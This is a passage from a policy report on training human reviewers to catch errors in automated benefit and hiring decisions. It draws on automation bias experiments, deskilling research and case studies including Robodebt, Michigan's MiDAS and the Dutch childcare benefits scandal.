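US agencies are using more AI despite similar shortages of expertise. In GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), 11 agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. In GAO's 2026 review of 13 AI purchases, officials at all five agencies interviewed said that limited access to experts such as data scientists made it harder to buy AI. Officials also said they had to work out for themselves how to buy it. Four of the agencies didn't systematically record what they learned from their purchases because their policies didn't require it, and they have agreed to change this. GAO didn't choose the purchases to represent all federal AI. But if a department as large as the VA lacks people who can judge bids, a small county benefits office is unlikely to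 have them.

### Private employers

Large companies are the most likely to need these skills. In the ICO's impact assessment, 10 percent of large UK businesses reported using ADM in 2024, compared with 1 percent overall. Employers can misuse a tool through its settings. The assessment reports that when the regulator audited recruitment software, it found filters that let recruiters exclude candidates by characteristics that equality law protects, and tools that guessed gender or ethnicity from a candidate's name. Recruiters who understand these vendor-built features can refuse to use them.

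In one government survey, 84 percent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 percent said they do so significantly, and 2 percent reported no oversight. These figures are self-reported.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) gives a less reassuring account, drawn from 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten spoke of having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance with the rules, 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks, and six mentioned a lack of systematic tests for bias. The participants were recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and many worked for software companies, so the numbers can't be applied to employers in general. But they suggest that even people who work with AI every day often trust a vendor's claims without checking them.

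Employers may also underestimate the cost of oversight. The ICO estimates that its new guidance will cost an organisation £111, which covers one manager reading it for 3 hours and 10 minutes at £35 an hour. The ICO does not estimate the cost of the continuing work of checking suppliers, testing for fairness and keeping records, which it attributes mainly to the law rather than the guidance. At the same hourly rate, the invented agency's 1,670 hours of review would cost about £58,000 a year.

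## What must reviewers know, and does training them work?

Extra hours of review achieve little if reviewers can't recognise a wrong output. Practice seems to help. In simulator experiments, people who had seen a system fail were much better at catching the same kind of failure later. Telling people about the limits of AI has worked less well. None of the trials below involved caseworkers or recruiters. Even well-trained reviewers may approve wrong outputs if their employer discourages overrides.

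### Four kinds of knowledge

A reviewer has to know the subject, the system, her own habits and the procedure for acting on a doubt.

| Knowledge | A benefits reviewer knows that... | A recruiter knows that... | Without it, the reviewer... |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | a loan from a relative isn't income for this benefit | running a shop counts as managing a budget | finds a wrong output plausible |
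| The system's limits and usual errors | the software confuses people who share a name and birth date | the software transcribes some accents badly | checks the wrong things |
| One's own tendency to defer | she checks less after a long run of correct outputs | he looks harder for faults in a CV marked red | sees the evidence but explains it away |
| The procedure | the duty manager can lift a payment stop tonight | HR can reopen a rejected application | finds the error but can't correct it in time |

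Subject knowledge gives reviewers only limited protection against AI errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online used AI labels to make decisions about tutoring. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the other participants 76 percent. People who saw no AI suggestions made fewer mistakes on these questions, so the AI evidently misled some participants. When the AI gave written reasons for its answer, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The EDPS cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

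So even a caseworker with 20 years' experience needs to know where the software goes wrong. If it matches wage records by name and birth date, she can start by comparing national insurance numbers, which takes seconds.

It is harder to teach people about their own tendency to defer, because they rarely notice themselves doing it. Taking an implicit association test did not clearly protect recruiters against a biased tool. A more direct method is to record a reviewer's decision before she sees the output, which the EDPS suggests for tasks that aren't urgent. If she then changes her decision to match the output in 8 of 10 cases where it is wrong, she has evidence of her own tendency to defer.

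Procedure is probably the easiest of the four to teach, but employers often leave it out. The EDPS says many organisations don't make clear when reviewers should challenge an output, or even whether they may.

### Practising with a system that fails

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed during training, raising no alarm for 2 of 10 faults.

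In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had received only the warning, 80 percent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. The next time the aid missed a fault, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The first group had apparently learned from one failure during the test what the others had learned in training, but in a benefits office, that first failure could leave someone unable to pay rent.

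For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis. About three quarters of the students followed it, and the two groups did equally badly, so practice with missing alarms had not helped with wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they didn't check more when the aid raised no alarm. A reviewer who practises only on wrongful fraud flags may likewise get no better at noticing a mistake in a claim that the software passed.

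In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students on a similar simulator. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave all of them 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end. Of the 44 students who had seen the early mistake, 2 followed the last wrong diagnosis (4.5 percent), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4 percent). Because only 11 students made this error, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

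Students who had encountered a failure also checked correct diagnoses more carefully, looking at 97 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. The gap didn't shrink significantly during the longer sessions, but these lasted only two hours, which is too short to show whether it would last through a month of ordinary work.

Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed. The other five had looked at all of them, but four of them seemed not to have taken in what they saw. Telling reviewers to "open the bank statement" may therefore not be enough. Requiring them to write down the amount and date of the disputed deposit would make them read both.

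*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is consistent with these experiments if "prevented" means eliminated. The students in the 2010 experiment had all practiced for hours and been warned to cross-check every diagnosis, but some still followed a wrong one. Experiencing a failure made that mistake less common.

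### Does it help to know about AI?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from a source described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers also measured each person's background in AI with two quiz questions and questions about what they had used, studied or heard.

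People with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, an hour's introduction to AI could make some reviewers more likely to defer to AI advice.

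But the researchers didn't give anyone a course, so other differences between people could explain the pattern. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also uncertain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions fully correctly. The AI's advice was sometimes right, so people who rarely changed their answers may have ignored good advice along with bad.

The follow-up comes closer to a test of training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who study military decision-making and AI. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the first survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds, including those with correct advice, and the comparison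 group did so in 9.0 percent. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the comparison group about 18 percent.

It's unclear whether training made the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public. They also identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The model adjusts for practice scores and AI background, neither of which predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets may simply have tried harder because they expect to make such decisions in their careers.

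Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, in 44 and 45 percent of rounds, respectively. This is weak evidence about distrust, because the counts seem to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that it was still being tested. The young members of the public made almost no distinction. Reviewers can adjust their trust in this way only if the agency tells them how the software performed, for example that one fraud flag in five is right.

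Trials that teach AI literacy directly provide less evidence about catching errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how a language model works by playing the part of one being trained. These 141 people rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 people in a control group, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations. The trial was about resisting persuasion, and people who feel more literate don't necessarily find more mistakes. In the 2025 experiment with high-school students, which did count mistakes, a short text about ChatGPT's limitations made no difference.

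### From the simulator to the office

Operators of the simulator learn within about a minute whether a repair has worked. A caseworker who approves a wrongful refusal may never hear about it if the claimant doesn't appeal, and recruiters hear even less about the people they reject. The students who had received only a warning caught up after missing one fault because they found out they had missed it. Office workers may not catch up this way, so they probably need deliberate practice more than the students did.

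The students had also spent hours diagnosing faults by hand before they worked with the aid, whereas a new caseworker may never have decided a claim without software. The students could get every reading they needed with a mouse click, but the fact that would clear a claimant may exist only in her sister's text messages.

Other differences make oversight easier in an office. Pilots and control-room operators may have only seconds to respond, often while doing several tasks at once. A caseworker can usually put a file aside and phone the claimant, if her targets allow it.

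Answers in the simulator are also either right or wrong. Practice can teach a reviewer to spot when software has mixed up two people's wages, because the trainer can prove the mistake. Whether an applicant is "adaptable" is a matter of judgement, so a trainer who marks such answers right or wrong may only be teaching recruiters to share the trainer's opinion. For tasks like this, the EDPS wants employers to give reviewers criteria for a good decision. Error-based training probably suits benefits better than hiring, although recruiters can still practise on garbled transcripts and misread dates.

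### A short course for benefits reviewers

The course sketched here is for people who review refusals of an income-tested grant. It takes two days:

1. On the first morning, trainees learn what counts as income and decide 12 claims without software. The claims include a loan, a gift, back pay and a joint bank account.
2. That afternoon, someone who runs the system explains which records it reads, how often it is wrong and for which claimants. Trainees examine past errors of every common type, including errors in claims that the software approved.
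3. On the second morning, they review 30 claims with the software's output, 9 of which are wrong. They note the document that settled each claim and find out immediately whether they were right.
4. That afternoon, they reverse a refusal in a practice copy of the benefit system, write the reasons and report a fault. The trainer plays a team leader who wants to know why they are behind.

This covers most of what the EDPS expects from training, including how the system works, examples of its failures, and the actions and tools available to the reviewer. The EDPS also wants reviewers to know the purpose of their work and which kind of error to watch for most, so the trainer would explain that a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful payment. Experienced caseworkers could skip the first morning if they decide the 12 claims correctly.

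The main risk is that trainees become too suspicious. Practice is efficient when nine of 30 outputs are wrong, but only 5 percent of live outputs are wrong in the invented agency described earlier. Suppose the course raises the share of errors that reviewers there correct from 40 to 60 percent, but also raises the share of correct outputs they wrongly override from 2 to 4 percent. The final error rate then rises from 4.9 to 5.8 percent, even though reviewers correct 50 percent more errors. At that correction rate, the course improves decisions only if reviewers wrongly override less than about 3 percent of correct outputs. Trainers should tell trainees the real error rate and include correct outputs that look odd.

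An agency can find out whether the course works by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first. An agency with 40 reviewers could then run a seeded error test over the next two months, giving each reviewer 10 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones. If the trained group caught 55 percent of the errors and the others caught 40 percent, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 10 points, and somewhat more because the same reviewer's results tend to be similar. The agency should repeat the test after six months, before the second group takes the course, to see whether the effect lasts. At 20 minutes per case, each round takes 800 hours, so small agencies would need to run a trial together.

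Practice can also continue after the course. Airports use software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends this technique to keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare. A benefits agency could plant a wrong output among reviewers' cases every week or two and explain the answer the same day. It would have to keep these practice cases separate from those it uses to measure the course's effect, because reviewers also learn from the feedback.

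### Losing the skill

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system for it. Much of the recent concern about it comes from a 2025 study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the video, and doctors then used it for some patients but not others.

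*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

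The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Each period had different patients, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the second group may have been healthier in ways they didn't measure. The clinics were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those done with AI, and doctors in a hurry may find fewer adenomas. Three months also seems a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the highlight, which they might reverse quickly.

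Caseworkers and recruiters could pick up the same habit. A caseworker whose software lists every suspicious deposit may stop reading the rest of the bank statement, and a recruiter may stop looking for unusual strengths that no score reflects. But interpreting a document is different from spotting a shape on a moving image, so the Polish result is a poor guide to the size of the effect in either job.

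Having reviewers decide some cases without seeing the software's output is a sensible precaution against deskilling. If the agency with 5,000 flagged claims a year hides the output in one claim in 20, its staff get 250 practice cases a year. Those decisions can also help the agency estimate how often the software is wrong. But it would struggle to detect deskilling in any one person. The Polish researchers needed more than 1,400 examinations to establish a fall of six points, and even then their estimate had a wide range.

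New staff have a different problem, because they never learned the skill in the first place. They could spend their first few weeks deciding claims by hand, much as child-welfare workers in Allegheny County made decisions before the county gave them scores.

Bainbridge (1983) explained that these skills matter most when automation fails, because a person who takes over from a machine usually does so when something has gone wrong, and therefore needs more skill than average. The EDPS gives the example of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. All 228 people on board died. Investigators found that the pilots lacked training in handling such a situation manually. Caseworkers don't face such emergencies, but they may also have to take over at short notice if their agency switches off a faulty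 model.

### Targets and blame

Suppose the course works, and a reviewer now notices three doubtful refusals a day that she would once have approved. Her target is 21 cases in a seven-hour day, or 20 minutes each. Each doubtful case takes her 40 minutes because she has to contact the claimant, so she finishes 18 cases and misses her target every day. The more errors the course teaches her to notice, the further she falls below the target, and she can meet it again by going back to approving doubtful refusals.

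Similarly, in Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the volume of debt notices discouraged staff from reviewing them properly, according to the EDPS. In Poland, some local managers feared scrutiny from their superiors and discouraged or prohibited counsellors from overriding the profiling program, so better judgement about profiles was of no use to those counsellors.

The EDPS therefore treats training as one of several things that an employer owes its reviewers:

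- stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours
- enough time for each review, with more for decisions that take judgement
- authority to override the system without fear of the consequences
- training and continuing support
- an investigation of the whole process when something goes wrong, rather than a search for someone to blame.

The EDPS illustrates the first item with social media moderators, who often work for subcontractors and have seconds to judge violent material, without psychological support. People in such conditions are unlikely to review well. The EDPS's list draws on research and past failures but doesn't estimate how much each measure would improve error detection.

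Fear of blame probably discourages overrides more than approvals. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. A reviewer who approves a wrong refusal can say she followed the system, but if she overrides a correct refusal, the mistake is visibly hers.

Employers can address this by holding reviewers responsible for how they reviewed the case: whether they opened the relevant records, asked the claimant questions and gave a reason that fits the evidence. A reviewer who did all of that and still got the answer wrong shouldn't be penalized, whether she overrode the software or agreed with it. Removing accountability wouldn't solve the problem, because people check more carefully when they have to answer for their work.

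## What has happened when trained people were missing?

Staff lacked knowledge they needed in the Australian, Michigan and Dutch benefits scandals, which people often cite as evidence that automated decisions need trained reviewers. But in each case somebody understood what was going wrong and said so, and the agency carried on for months or years. The Australian and Michigan systems followed fixed rules, while the Dutch tax office used a model that learned from data.

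### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the software compared the income people had reported to the department with the income in tax office records. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the software spread the tax office figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

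Averaging causes false debts because Australian benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. In a simplified, invented example, a student's full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn A$400 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above that. She is employed by one shop all year but gets shifts only in the holidays. She earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, when she claims nothing, and claims the full A$500 in each of the other 13, when she earns nothing. She reports her earnings correctly and owes nothing.

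The tax record shows only that the shop paid her A$26,000 that year, so the calculation goes:

average income = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

benefit at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = A$200 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × (500 − 200) = A$3,900

If she didn't reply to the letter, the early version of the system would also have added a 10 percent recovery fee, for a total of A$4,290.

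Averaging can also hide real overpayments. Suppose a man claims the full benefit all year, earns A$800 every second fortnight and reports none of it. The department overpays him by A$200 in each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600. But his income averages A$400 a fortnight, exactly the limit, so the software finds no debt. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry writes in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

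Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked income discrepancies and could demand pay records from employers. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department found about 300,000 discrepancies a year and investigated the 20,000 it considered riskiest. Under the new system, the department stopped using its power to demand records and in effect made benefit recipients the reviewers, expecting them to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17.

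Recipients were poorly placed to do this job. Many who complained to the Ombudsman hadn't realised that the software would average their income unless they entered it fortnight by fortnight. The first letters left out the compliance team's phone number, and staff on the general lines didn't always know how the system worked, which Glenn blamed on poor communication and training. The online service then failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of contract and labour-hire workers to handle enquiries, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

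The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One Melbourne mother told reporters that the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning (Michael West Media, *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair*, 2026). Beach also refers to many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts. The new settlement covers partners and relatives who became mentally ill because of such a death.

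The first settlement, approved in 2021, gave the victims about A$112 million on top of refunds. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, uncovered thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen, and the lawyers used them to seek more money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026).

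Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The fixed payment is A$1,750 for most people who had repaid money and A$1,000 for most others who can show a loss. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the dates for fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones. Some people will therefore wait more than a decade for full compensation. The New Daily reports that robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. Ministers had expected the package that included robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

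Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six people referred by the Royal Commission had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both were senior officials who had misled other parts of government. Michael West Media reports that the anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, and ruled out referring anyone for criminal charges. SBS reports that a separate inquiry found two former heads of the department had broken the public service's code of conduct, one 12 times and the other 13.

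### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost US$47 million, in October 2013. The software decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in 2019, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. When the software found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant failed to reply within ten days or ticked the wrong box, the software could automatically determine that they had committed fraud. It also spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, much as Robodebt did, so a claimant who had correctly reported a week without pay could appear to have lied.

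The state auditor also found that the system approved and paid benefits, then reversed its own approvals and issued demands for repayment, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016).

Employees did not have to check the system's fraud findings. The agency had designed the system to run without human intervention, according to a state report quoted by FOX 17. Government Technology reported that it ran that way from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating as far back as 2007.

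This removed the only people who could have asked about intent. Fraud means deliberately giving false information, and a mismatch between two records can't establish that. A caseworker could have found out with one phone call whether the records differed because an employer had entered the wrong week or a claimant had confused gross and net pay.

The accused person had 30 days to contest the finding and could then lose wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the disputed amount. But many people never received a notice, according to Michigan Public (2016). The agency had sent many notices to online accounts that people no longer used because they had gone back to work.

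In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 percent of the automated findings re-examined by then were wrong. A larger state review, completed later and reported by *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, found that about 34,000 of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings (85 percent) were wrong, as were about 10,000 of another 22,589 findings (44 percent) in which a person had played some part.

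In autumn 2015, the agency began having employees check the findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that lawmakers then passed a bill to stop it from finding fraud based only on discrepancies identified by a computer, and that the state reassigned the agency's head. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million to settle their case. Divided among 34,000 wrong findings, that would be less than US$600 each, although people who had paid also got refunds. In *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that it would replace the software, ten years after its launch.

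### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare. From 2013, the tax office that pays it used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The authority called this unlawful and discriminatory.

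Unlike Michigan, the Netherlands had kept its reviewers. But according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could ask parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, but couldn't tell whether the model had flagged a parent because of a suspicious invoice or a foreign passport.

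The review did so much damage because a parent who couldn't account for a small part of her childcare costs then had to repay the whole year's benefit. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a report by a Dutch parliamentary committee, describes this "all or nothing" rule. Suppose childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 80 percent, or €12,000. If the parent can prove that she paid only €14,900, a proportionate calculation gives her 80 percent of that, €11,920, so she owes €80. Under the tax office's rule, she owed the full €12,000. If officials also decided that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, she couldn't get a normal repayment plan.

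Parents lost homes, jobs and relationships because of these debts. By late 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, far more than the few hundred who first attracted attention. The risk model played no part in many of these cases, because the tax office also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts, but parents with larger losses have waited years for the rest. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021, though the money stayed within the state. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax office. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that parliament, government and the courts had failed these families, and that the same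 could happen again.

### Two recent failures in Washington

In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was hiring thousands of officers and used an AI tool to sort recruits by experience. Former police officers took a four-week online course, while others were supposed to spend eight weeks at an academy. NBC News reported in January 2026, citing two officials, that the tool had put most of the recruits on the short course. It searched their CVs for the word "officer", so it classed compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers as former police. The agency noticed the error in the autumn and began to check CVs by hand, but by then it had sent some recruits to field offices without the proper training.

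This was almost entirely a failure of review. Anyone who read the CVs would have seen that a compliance officer isn't a police officer, and the staff had the authority to correct the list. NBC's account doesn't establish what training the staff had received on the tool. An hour spent comparing 50 CVs with the tool's results would almost certainly have been enough.

In the second case, ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer with no experience of health care or government had built an AI tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs to find contracts the department could cancel. The tool marked more than 2,000. It valued over a thousand contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth as little as US$35,000. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

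The engineer told ProPublica that he would never recommend simply following his code's output. He could program and knew the output needed checking, but he lacked the subject knowledge to judge whether a hospital could do without a contract. It's unclear how many of the two dozen cancellations were due to the tool, since the department was cutting contracts anyway.

### Would training have prevented the harm?

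The table separates five possible causes of the three scandals.

| Cause | Australia | Michigan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | Designers misread the law; phone staff didn't know the system | Nobody assessed intent | Reviewers didn't know the reasons for a score |
| Unlawful design | Debts based on averages alone | Fraud findings without fair notice | Nationality as a risk indicator |
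| Removed staff | Officers stopped collecting pay records | No reviewer for 22 months | Reviewers stayed |
| Money | Expected savings of A$1.7 billion | Fines went into the agency's own fund | Fraud checks were supposed to pay for themselves |
| Ignored warnings | Lawyers, tribunals and frontline staff | Successful appeals | An in-house lawyer and the national ombudsman |

Robodebt began with a gap in knowledge. In June 2014, officials in the department's compliance branch wrote that the law already let them average income. The Royal Commission called this a complete misunderstanding of a section that allows averaging only in specific circumstances. The officials weren't lawyers, and a good course in social security law might have stopped the idea at that point.

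But colleagues corrected them within months. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised in 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. That year the Department of Human Services also compared averaged debts with the amounts its staff had calculated by hand, and found that just over 95 percent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result was still a clear warning.

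The officials drafting the proposal responded by removing the word "averaging". The version that went to Cabinet said there would be no change to how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by an Australian MP, summarises the corruption findings, including that Mark Withnell, a senior manager, intentionally misled officials of the other department while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Training wouldn't have helped by then, because the people in charge already had the information and were hiding it.

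Frontline staff understood the problem too. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department that the way it calculated debts had changed dramatically and that her superiors were misleading her about it. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*, Taylor said that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that nobody acted on her warning and that she resigned that July. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had epistemic access and fitting intentions but lacked causal power, which more training would not have given her.

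People outside the department also had doubts. A tax office director asked in July 2017 for assurances about how the department was using his agency's data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard benefit appeals, repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department continued the scheme.

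The Ombudsman's investigation was an outside check that failed. In April 2017 Glenn wrote that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, "based on the information which is available" to the department. The student's A$3,900 debt would also count as accurate if the only information available were her yearly pay. Glenn recommended better letters, clearer screens and more support, but didn't question whether the department could lawfully base a debt on an average. Lack of expertise may not explain this. According to Chaney's statement, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office during the investigation, and even a well-trained investigator may reach the wrong conclusion if officials lie to him.

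Phone staff trained in how the system worked could have told callers to enter their pay fortnight by fortnight, which would have eliminated many false debts. This wouldn't have helped people who never got the letter or no longer had their payslips. For them, someone had to get the records from employers. If that took two hours per case, an invented but modest figure, 783,000 reviews would need almost 1,200 officers who each spent 1,320 hours a year on them, and the savings depended on not hiring those officers.

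Seven of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations call for training or induction, and three of those are for government lawyers. None is specifically about teaching staff to check an automated debt.

### Where a reviewer would have helped

Michigan has the best evidence that missing reviewers caused harm, because the state counted errors with and without them. Of the 40,195 automated findings, 85 percent were wrong, compared with 44 percent of the findings in cases that staff handled. If staff had reduced the automated error rate to 44 percent, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false accusations, though about 17,700 findings would still have been wrong. The estimate is rough because the cases staff handled may have been different to begin with.

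The agency needed much better reviewers than it had, and training probably would have helped. A caseworker who knows what counts as intent, and who has to speak to the claimant and the employer before alleging fraud, should be wrong far less than 44 percent of the time. But the agency also had to want fewer fraud findings. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a fund that came mostly from fines on fraud claims grew from US$3.1 million in 2011 to US$155 million, and lawmakers used US$10 million of it to balance the state budget. This doesn't prove that anyone tolerated false accusations for the money, but it does mean that the accusations didn't hurt any public budget.

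In the Netherlands, better training for the model's developers might have kept nationality out of the score, and fewer immigrant families would then have faced a review. But it wouldn't have helped the parent who could prove only €14,900. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so a caseworker trained in benefits law before then would have learned to demand the full €12,000.

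Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in March 2017 that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set her memo aside, and parliament learned of it only years later. In August 2017, the national ombudsman also recommended compensation for more than 200 families. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims in 2024.

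Training alone would therefore have prevented very little of the harm in Australia or the Netherlands. In Michigan it could have prevented much of it, if the agency had also put people back into the decision and given them time. A short briefing and a quick check would probably have been enough to stop ICE's mistake. These scandals are also a biased sample, because no one holds an inquiry when a trained caseworker notices that a wage record belongs to somebody else and corrects it. They can't be used to measure how much harm good reviewers prevent every day.

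The Australian and Arkansas cases are better evidence about how warnings were handled than about the absence of trained people. SBS reports that the inquiry into Australian public servants found intimidating leadership and a workplace where people saw criticism as delaying government policy. Arkansas went ahead with its home-care algorithm against expert advice. Australia's Royal Commission wants frontline staff to have a say in designing new programmes and a proper way to report problems afterwards. It also wants officials to identify important tribunal decisions and tell senior staff about them.

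Reading those decisions takes no knowledge of AI. The Associated Press reports that when people in Michigan appealed against a computer's finding of fraud, the finding was upheld in only 8 percent of cases, and 64 percent ended in dismissal. Appeals may overstate the error rate, as in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, but any manager who saw those figures each month had enough reason to stop the automatic findings and review a hundred files.

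## What training does the law require?

Organisations in the EU must help their staff learn about AI, and from December 2027 they must assign trained people to oversee high-risk systems. US and Canadian federal agencies have similar duties. None of these rules specifies how long the training must last or how many errors a trained reviewer should catch. Australia's new rules on automated decisions don't require training.

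| Rule | Who needs training | In what | By when | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who use AI for an organisation | AI literacy suited to their work | Since 2 February 2025 | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | People who oversee high-risk systems | Whatever the oversight requires | 2 December 2027 for benefits and employment, with exceptions for older systems | National authorities |
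| EU Platform Work Directive | People who oversee a platform's automated systems | Evaluating the systems and overriding their decisions | 2 December 2026, through national law | Data protection and labour authorities |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | People who operate high-impact AI in federal agencies | Interpreting the output and managing its risks | 3 April 2026 | The agency itself |
| Canada's directive | Federal staff who review and explain automated decisions | How the system works | For systems built or bought since April 2020 | The department and the Treasury Board Secretariat |
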